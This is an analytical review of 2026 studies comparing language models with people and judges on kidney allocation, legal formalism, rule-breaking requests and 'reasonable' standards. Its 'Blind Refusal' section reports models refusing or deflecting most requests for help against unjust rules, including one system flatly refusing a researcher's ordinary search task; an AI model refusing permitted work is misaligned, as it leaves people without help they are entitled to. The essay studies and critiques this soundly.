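Some judgments only appear to conflict. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models a case in which two patients need the same kidney. Patients A and B are identical except that B smoked, drank heavily, abused drugs or ate badly, which may have damaged B's kidneys. The researchers ran seven of the models with and without reasoning, and compared the models' answers with people's answers from an earlier study.

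The researchers asked the model about responsibility in stages, first for the behaviour, then for the illness, and then for the denial of treatment. In a second version of the case, patient B has stopped the behaviour and has the same medical prospects as patient A, and the model decides who gets the kidney.

| Question | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Is B responsible for the behaviour? (1–5) | 4.43 | 4.42 |
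| Is B responsible for the illness? (1–5) | 3.76 | 3.94 |
| Is B responsible for being denied the kidney? (1–5) | 3.37 | 3.56 |
| Is it unfair to decide by B's behaviour? (1–7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Decides at random who gets the kidney | 83% | 29% |

Models and people agreed closely about the behaviour, and models with reasoning turned on also matched people on the other two questions about responsibility. But 68% of people gave the kidney to patient A, while models usually chose at random.

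This would be a contradiction only with an extra premise:

1. Patient B is partly responsible for the illness.
2. People who are responsible for their illness have a weaker claim to treatment.
3. So patient B has a weaker claim to the kidney.

The models rated a decision based on behaviour as unfair because they accepted the first premise and rejected the second. Many doctors and philosophers share this combination of views. Hosseini and colleagues therefore describe the models as internally consistent but following a different principle from most people.

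Other answers fit together too. Models held patient B much less responsible when B could not have known about the risk, while people's ratings hardly changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning off chose at random in every kidney and lung cancer case, but favoured the non-smoker in 85% of hip replacement cases. In the hip cases, smoking did not cause the illness but made surgery riskier. A judge who ignores past fault but considers medical risk could reasonably treat the hip cases differently from the others.

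Models with reasoning off, however, gave patient A the kidney 37% of the time when B had known the risk and 13% of the time when B had no way of knowing. If the models followed a rule of ignoring fault, B's knowledge should make no difference. These figures are averages over several models, so some may ignore fault while others act on it.

#### Choosing at random and being undecided

An earlier study from the same research group seems to have found the opposite. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. When the choices included flipping a coin, people chose it much more often than any of the models did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or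 "I need more information" made little difference.

Even without a coin, the models' answers varied less than people's. About 17% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models'. Interviewed in *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini suggests that people may express indecision because they do not want responsibility for the choice. If so, a model that lacks this hesitation is not necessarily a worse judge. But a user who gets a confident answer may not realize that reasonable people disagree.

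Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to the cases used. In the later study, the patients differed only in a way that the models judged unfair to consider, so choosing at random was a firm decision to give both an equal chance. The earlier study's cases included differences that the models were willing to act on. Changing the random option to "flip a coin" in the later study did not alter the result. The later study also used newer models, so the cases may not explain all of the difference.

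The earlier study also shows why coherence is not enough. In one experiment, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. That rule gives a transitive ranking. People's judgments were less tidy but arguably more sensible, because they generally favoured younger patients but could choose an older one if the younger was a heavy drinker with a history of cancer.

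Dickerson and colleagues then trained four small models on people's choices. The models began to choose the coin flip, but in more than 60% of the cases where they did, the person they were predicting had made a firm choice. They also missed over 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped the coin. Training can therefore make a model choose the coin flip more often without matching the cases where people do. The models may still be able to recognise a hard case, because it is difficult to predict when an individual will hesitate.

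### Do the stated reasons produce the verdict?

Hosseini and colleagues read the reasoning models wrote before allocating the kidney. They looked at responses in which a model rated patient B highly responsible but still chose at random. In most of these, the model acknowledged B's responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. The researchers take this as evidence that the models deliberately refused to act on responsibility.

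The written reasons fit the verdicts but may not have caused them. Most models also chose at random when reasoning was turned off and they had written no argument for doing so. Training could have given them a tendency towards equal treatment that produces both the choice and, when reasoning is turned on, a justification for it.

Swapping in an expert's opposing argument usually reversed models' decisions on MoReBench's dilemmas, so written reasons can still influence a model's choice. But when a model writes its own argument, it may only be defending a verdict it would have given anyway.

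Another way to check is to compare a model's judgments across cases. If a model says that past behaviour should not affect treatment, it should not favour the lighter drinker when two patients have the same medical prospects. The models in the 2025 kidney study did favour lighter drinkers, but those cases did not say that the patients' prospects were equal. Recording one model's stated principle and giving it cases with and without that detail would show whether the principle predicts its choices.

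### Imitation and moral competence

The distinction between moral performance and moral competence comes from the 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas, May and colleagues. Wasson and colleagues use it to argue that good moral answers do not show that a model weighs values. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A competent moral judge reaches verdicts by weighing the values at stake.
2. Developers train models to predict likely text, and nothing in that goal requires weighing values.
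3. So a model could give acceptable moral answers without weighing anything.
4. A judge who weighs values can rank the options from better to worse, and a ranking never goes in a circle.
5. Models' choices often go in circles, or change with the order of the options.
6. So in those cases, acceptable answers are not evidence of competence.

The second premise is true but supports little by itself. A training goal does not determine how a model achieves it, and a system may predict moral arguments better if it keeps track of the considerations in them. Lazar thinks models do gain some deep moral understanding by learning to predict text. The third step therefore shows only that imitation is possible, and the argument depends on the evidence in the fifth step.

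The fourth premise is more doubtful than it looks, because someone can pay attention to every relevant value and still judge act A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. This can happen if a judge scores the three acts from 1 to 3 on each of three faults and calls one act worse than another when it scores higher on at least two.

| | Harm | Dishonesty | Disrespect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
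| Act B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Act C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

By this rule, B is worse than A, C is worse than B, and A is worse than C. The judge combines the scores poorly but bases every verdict on morally relevant facts. Likewise, a circle in a model's choices shows that no single ranking produced them, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the values involved. A reversal caused by the order of the options is stronger evidence against competence, because the order has no moral relevance.

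Another objection is that people are incoherent too, so few would count as competent if incoherence ruled out competence. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that the order and framing of moral questions can reverse people's judgments. But they also cite research by Regenwetter and colleagues in which people's moral judgments satisfied transitivity, under statistical models that allow for some variation. The two sets of results are hard to compare exactly, because researchers can read an AI model's choice probabilities directly but have to estimate a person's from repeated answers.

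Lazar replies that other safeguards make up for human incoherence. Institutions hold people accountable, neighbours and colleagues enforce norms informally, and people share a broadly similar moral psychology. A manager who treats two late employees differently may have to explain the decision to both. If a model gives two managers inconsistent advice in separate conversations, no one will ask for an explanation unless someone compares the answers. Lazar also sees no reason to hold AI systems only to the standard that people meet.

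Outsiders can use such comparisons to test a model's coherence without access to its inner workings. The results are more useful for finding faults than for proving competence. A model that always picked the longer description as the worse act would never produce a circular ranking, as long as no two descriptions were the same length. To detect this, a tester would also have to vary the act and the length of its description separately.

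## Legal rules, unjust rules and the reasonable person

Judges can keep their decisions consistent across cases by following statutes and precedents (earlier rulings on the same legal question). Formalism means deciding a case by the legal rule alone, without regard to sympathy or the merits of the outcome. Legal realists say that policy, morality and personal reactions also influence judges, and many of them think this improves the law. Two experiments have tested whether formalism or realism better describes how language models judge, using cases that human judges had already decided.

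### An appeal in a war crimes case

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The appeal closely follows a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial court convicted a general of aiding and abetting war crimes for supplying men and equipment to an allied army that was committing atrocities. He argues on appeal that the prosecution had to prove he specifically directed his help towards the crimes, not just towards the war.

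Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants read a precedent that such proof is unnecessary, which supports upholding the conviction, while others read one that it is necessary, which supports reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. His attitude after the war has no bearing on the legal question.

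GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. These rates were calculated from the differences and regression results that Posner and Saran published.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
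| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Sympathy made little difference to GPT-4o or the students. The judges were much more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant when the precedent supported conviction. But there were only about eight judges per version, so each of their percentages is imprecise. As a group, they upheld the conviction more often when the precedent opposed it.

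Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applied precedent correctly. Their conclusion is generous, because GPT-4o upheld 76% of the convictions when the precedent supported reversal, compared with 60% for the students. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so these decisions were not necessarily wrong. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may lean towards upholding because most real appeals fail.

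The judges wrote like formalists, citing law and rarely policy. None mentioned sympathy in their written explanations, even though the defendant's character apparently influenced them. Human judges' stated reasons can therefore be as poor a guide to their verdicts as a model's. GPT-4o never wrote an explanation that supported the opposite of its decision, but three of the 31 judges did, perhaps because they had only an hour.

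Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it acknowledged the defendant's work for reconciliation but dismissed it. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it defended the precedent with policy arguments and upheld the conviction every time. GPT-4o could, however, describe judges who depart from the rule. When asked to predict how five fictional judges with different philosophies would rule, it predicted that two would reverse.

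Sympathy did have an effect when GPT-4o was prompted to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. It agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic. Posner and Saran say this made it more like a human judge, but the human judges had been less likely to uphold the conviction of the sympathetic defendant.

They also ran the experiment on six other models, including Gemini 3 Pro. All except GPT-4.1 were closer to the students than to the judges, but this can be misleading. Gemini 3 Pro differed from the students by 33 percentage points on average and from the judges by about 59. A model that always followed the precedent would differ from the students by about 35 points and from the judges by about 58, so Gemini 3 Pro was probably far more formalist than the students.

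A few models responded to sympathy, but not consistently. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the sympathetic details because it had to work from summaries. But it received summaries of only the precedent and the trial judgment. The details about the defendant's character were in the facts and briefs, which it received in full.

### Rules and standards in a car accident case

A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule, because it states exactly what counts as breaking it. "Drive at a safe speed" is a standard, because someone has to judge what is safe in the circumstances. Rules make decisions predictable, while standards allow for facts that lawmakers did not foresee.

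*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared how GPT-5 and 61 US federal judges handled each kind of law. It used an experiment by Klerman and Spamann about a woman badly injured in a car her friend was driving. Her damages for pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life come to $750,000. Nebraska law would allow her the full amount, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

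The accident happened in one of these states while both people lived in the other, and the lawsuit is in a third. If the court is in Wyoming, it must follow a rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. If it is in South Dakota, it must follow a standard and apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied which person was more sympathetic, making eight versions in total.

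GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. The judges gave it 52% of the time. Sympathy did not noticeably affect either.

| Court | Law that should apply | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas, with the cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas, with the cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
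| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |

The judges usually did not apply the cap, whatever the law required. They applied it in 32% of cases where the expected answer was Kansas law and in 30% of cases where it was Nebraska law. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation, but acknowledge that there were too few judges to establish this.

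Gemini 3 Pro also gave the expected answer every time. GPT-4o did so in 90% of runs, Llama 4 Maverick in 75% and GPT-4.1 in 50%. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the state where the two people lived, regardless of which state's court was hearing the case. This made it always right in the South Dakota cases and always wrong in the Wyoming ones, so a test with only South Dakota cases would have missed the error.

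### Error or moral judgment?

Klerman and Spamann count every departure from the expected answer as an error, but Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one correct answer. Under the legal commentary behind the standard, the state where both people live is only "likely" to have the most significant relationship, and there are other connections to consider. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place there, which is at least an arguable reading of the standard.

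Of the 61 judges, 48 decided under South Dakota's standard. The other 13 decided under Wyoming's clearer rule, and 10 of them (77%) gave the expected answer. If South Dakota's standard really allows either answer, GPT-5's perfect score there shows that it used its discretion the same way 100 times, not that it was more accurate than the judges.

Realists would add that judges should sometimes depart from the law. Legislators cannot foresee every case, and judges who soften a rule can prevent absurd results and help the public accept the law. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down damage caps as unconstitutional, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after these judges had taken part. The judges who avoided the cap may have been responding to a real injustice.

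However, many of these judges seem to have made a mistake. Of the 17 South Dakota judges who applied Nebraska law when Kansas law was expected, nine wrote that the two people lived in different states. They counted a move made after the accident, but only where the people lived at the time of the accident matters. None of the 17 mentioned the cap. The judges may have given a technical reason to hide a moral one, but confusion under a 50-minute limit explains the result just as well.

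The two Wyoming judges who avoided the cap openly invoked a public policy exception. Departures from the law are easier to defend when judges explain them, because an appeal court can then examine the reason and decide whether it should apply to other injured people.

Leniency towards the sympathetic general is harder to defend as moral judgment. His remorse might justify a shorter sentence, but it doesn't change whether he helped an army commit atrocities. Posner and Saran note that a judge could arguably treat remorse as evidence of what the general intended, but no judge gave that reason.

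Formalists can also cite Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail decisions. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant was likely to flee. A statistical model predicted this better than the judges did, and the researchers estimated that using it could reduce jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. The model did better partly because many judges considered the seriousness of the charge, which the law had excluded. Posner and Saran reply that few areas of law have a single measurable aim.

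Their main argument against GPT-4o is that it decided like a law student. They reason that if it were a better judge than the professionals, law students would be too, and hardly anyone believes that. But students, who lack experience of running trials and assessing witnesses, may be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring a defendant's character when it is legally irrelevant.

Neither experiment included a case in which following the law would clearly have been wrong. GPT-5's perfect score therefore does not show whether the model would recognise an unjust law, or how it would respond to one.

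### Help with breaking a rule

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested this with users who wanted to break a rule rather than with judges. They used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help. In 209 of these, the controls, the rule is fair and the user has no good excuse for breaking it. In the other 1,081, which can be called the justified cases, the user has one of four kinds of reason:

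- The authority has no right to make the rule, as when a city council tries to regulate trade between states.
- The rule itself is unjust or absurd. One housing association charges every household the same fee for a pool that only residents of the expensive section can use.
- The authority applies a sound rule unfairly, for example by punishing one employee for something it lets others do.
- The rule is sound, but the situation calls for an exception, as when a hiker crosses private farmland because floods have washed out the only trail.

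The rules come from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, employers, landlords, families and online platforms. AI checkers rejected any justified case in which a politically moderate person would not immediately see the problem. They also rejected requests for forged documents, because a model would have a separate reason to refuse those. Two human reviewers each approved 98% of a sample of 200 finished cases.

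The researchers sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families. Without being told which model had written each reply, GPT-5.4 judged whether it gave advice the user could act on. It classified the other replies as flat refusals or deflections, which offer sympathy or suggest a lawyer but do not help with the request. Many of the requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in other contexts, such as how to defeat an alarm, so the table also gives results without those requests.

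| Model | Helped, justified cases | Helped, controls | Helped, justified cases without dangerous knowledge | Helped, controls without dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 58.0% | 33.5% | 83.3% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 3.8% | 64.3% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.1% | 2.9% | 50.2% | 1.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 32.3% | 3.8% | 53.0% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5 | 26.0% | 3.3% | 44.7% | 1.4% |
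| Qwen 3.5 397B | 14.8% | 0.0% | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 9.7% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| All 18 configurations | 24.6% | 4.2% | 40.4% | 7.1% |

Grok 4 helped most often in justified cases, but it also helped users break a third of the fair rules. GPT-5.4 almost never helped anyone. Gemini 3.1 Pro distinguished best between justified cases and fair rules when the request needed no dangerous knowledge, with a gap of 60 percentage points. Across all models, users challenging an illegitimate authority got help most often (33%), and those who needed an exception got it least often (23%).

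#### How much of the refusal is blind?

The models did not help in 75.4% of justified cases. Pattison and colleagues call this blind refusal, or refusal without regard to whether the rule is defensible, but that description does not fit most of the replies. More than half of the refusals discussed what was wrong with the rule, and many others cited a specific harm from the user's plan. Averaged over the 18 configurations, only about 14% of replies in justified cases refused without doing either. The true share is probably higher, because human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 was too quick to credit replies with discussing the rule's faults or citing a specific harm.

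A model can also agree that a rule is unjust but still have a good reason to reject the user's plan. In one case, a youth counsellor at a church wants to delete a record showing that a boy is gay, because the church elders would tell his violent father. Claude Opus 4.6 refused, partly because a missing record could hurt the boy if the abuse later came to light. In another case, a doctor wants to create duplicate patient records to avoid reporting immigrants to the authorities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out that duplicates can hide allergies and prescriptions.

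Both users have a strong moral case, and both plans carry risks. A good adviser might look for a safer way to protect the boy or the patients, but the scoring would count a safer plan as help only if it still got around the rule. The 75.4% therefore includes some defensible refusals. The most troubling replies cite a policy without addressing the person's situation.

#### Ability or training?

The models seem able to recognise a bad rule. They discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5% of justified cases, compared with 4.5% of controls. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about four out of five justified cases but assisted in only a third. Turning reasoning on made little difference for GPT-5.4, which assisted in 9.7% of justified cases with it and 9.9% without it.

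Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise reasons from the disposition to act on them. He argues that developers train models to obey the rules that apply to them, and that this training also leads the models to enforce other people's rules on users. While preparing the study, he asked two AI systems to find people who had sought advice online about getting around unjust rules. OpenAI's Codex flatly refused. Claude explained why it was reluctant, and accepted his answers to its concerns.

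This explanation fits the differences between companies' models, but it does not prove that training caused them, because the study did not compare any model before and after safety training. Another explanation is that a model cannot check a user's story. A volunteer bringing water to refugees and a thief could both ask how to disable a truck's tracking device and claim a good motive. A developer that believes most of these users are telling the truth might still decide that its model should refuse them all.

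Researchers could test this better by asking each model, in separate conversations, whether the rule is unjust, whether the user may break it, and whether the model will help. A model that answered yes to the first two questions but refused to help would be able to make the moral judgment but not be disposed to act on it. Repeating the test on versions of one model with different safety training would show how much the training contributes to such refusals.

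Applying the law strictly as a judge does not seem to make a model refuse to help users. Gemini 3 Pro followed the law perfectly in the accident case, and its close successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was among the models most willing to help people facing bad rules. The roles also differ, because a judge has a duty to apply the law, while an adviser can help someone decide whether a rule deserves obedience.

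### What counts as reasonable

Many legal standards depend on what is "reasonable". For example, a shop must clean up a spill within a reasonable time, but no statute sets the number of minutes. A court may consider what people usually do, what they ought to do, or both.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared people's and models' answers to 25 questions about reasonable amounts. The questions included how many weeks late a construction project may finish, how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home, how long a traffic stop should last, and how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation. About half of the 500 participants gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the others gave the amount they considered ideal. Twenty-six models from 2024 and 2025 answered each question 20 times, with instructions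 to give a number and no reasoning.

#### Three measures of agreement

The researchers compared the two sets of answers in three ways.

| Question the test asks | Questions with a clear difference |
|---|---|
| Do people's answers vary as much as models' answers? | 20 of 25 |
| Do the two sets of answers have the same overall distribution? | 23 of 25 |
| Does one group tend to give higher numbers? | 19 of 25 |

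The last test estimates the chance that a random model answer, *M*, is higher than a random human answer, *H*, with ties counting as half:

*P*(*M* > *H*) + ½*P*(*M* = *H*).

A result of 0.5 means that neither group tends to answer higher. The result was 0.51 for the time a company may take to accept a contract, although the models' answers varied less than people's. It was 0.94 for immigrant detention. Only four of the 25 questions had results above 0.8 or below 0.2. None of the tests found a clear difference on construction delays or how many inappropriate comments a colleague may make before someone reports them.

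Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgments fairly well, and that no typical answer was "wildly divergent". Immigrant detention seems to be an exception, because the median answer was 10 days for people and 90 for models. The statistical tests may make small differences look more certain than they are, because they treat 20 answers from one model as 20 independent sources.

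*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) offers further evidence that models can reproduce ordinary people's judgments. Arbel repeated three published studies with models in place of people, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. When judging whether someone had been careless, the models, like people, gave more weight to what others usually do than to costs and benefits, although legal textbooks teach the reverse. They also reproduced people's view that a lie about the essential nature of a transaction undermines consent more than other important lies do. Arbel suggests that courts could eventually consult models as a dictionary of reasonableness.

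#### Standards that become rules

The models' answers agreed more closely than people's did on most questions. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord should provide. Most gave $50 as a reasonable price for a permit to demonstrate in a park, while people's answers typically differed from the human median by $75. Patel and colleagues worry that models are treating a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Replacing a jury with a model would remove the disagreement that jurors bring to a case.

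Some of these answers may come from legal rules. California law presumes that 24 hours' notice from a landlord is reasonable, and US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order. A model that recalled these figures would be giving useful legal information, but not an independent judgment of what is reasonable. The uniformity also has exceptions, such as immigrant detention, where the models disagreed with one another far more than people did.

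#### Government, companies and demographic groups

Patel and colleagues also suspect that the models favour governments and companies.

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
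| Chance that a polluting company will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Other answers suggest the opposite. The models tended to set a lower limit than people did on what a city could charge for a demonstration permit. They also tolerated fewer data breaches at technology companies and smaller cost overruns by builders. The researchers did not write the questions to test for such a bias, and they call for further work with questions designed for that purpose.

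They also report that the models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and people with a university degree. They treated each group's 25 answers as a vector and compared its direction with that of the models' answers, where a score of 1 means the same direction. Men scored 0.702 and women 0.695. The largest gap, between people with and without a degree, was 0.018. These gaps were highly significant in the statistical tests, but the tests used thousands of simulated combinations of the same answers, and generating more combinations makes even a tiny gap look certain. According to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026), the researchers plan to repeat the study with more models and a more diverse group of people.

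The questions also left out circumstances a court would consider. A landlord may reasonably enter without notice to stop a burst pipe, but should give longer notice for a full day of repairs. A model that answered "24 hours" in both situations would be treating the standard as a rule. A model that gave this answer when it had no other facts might still adjust it sensibly once it had them, and testers could check by adding the burst pipe to the question.
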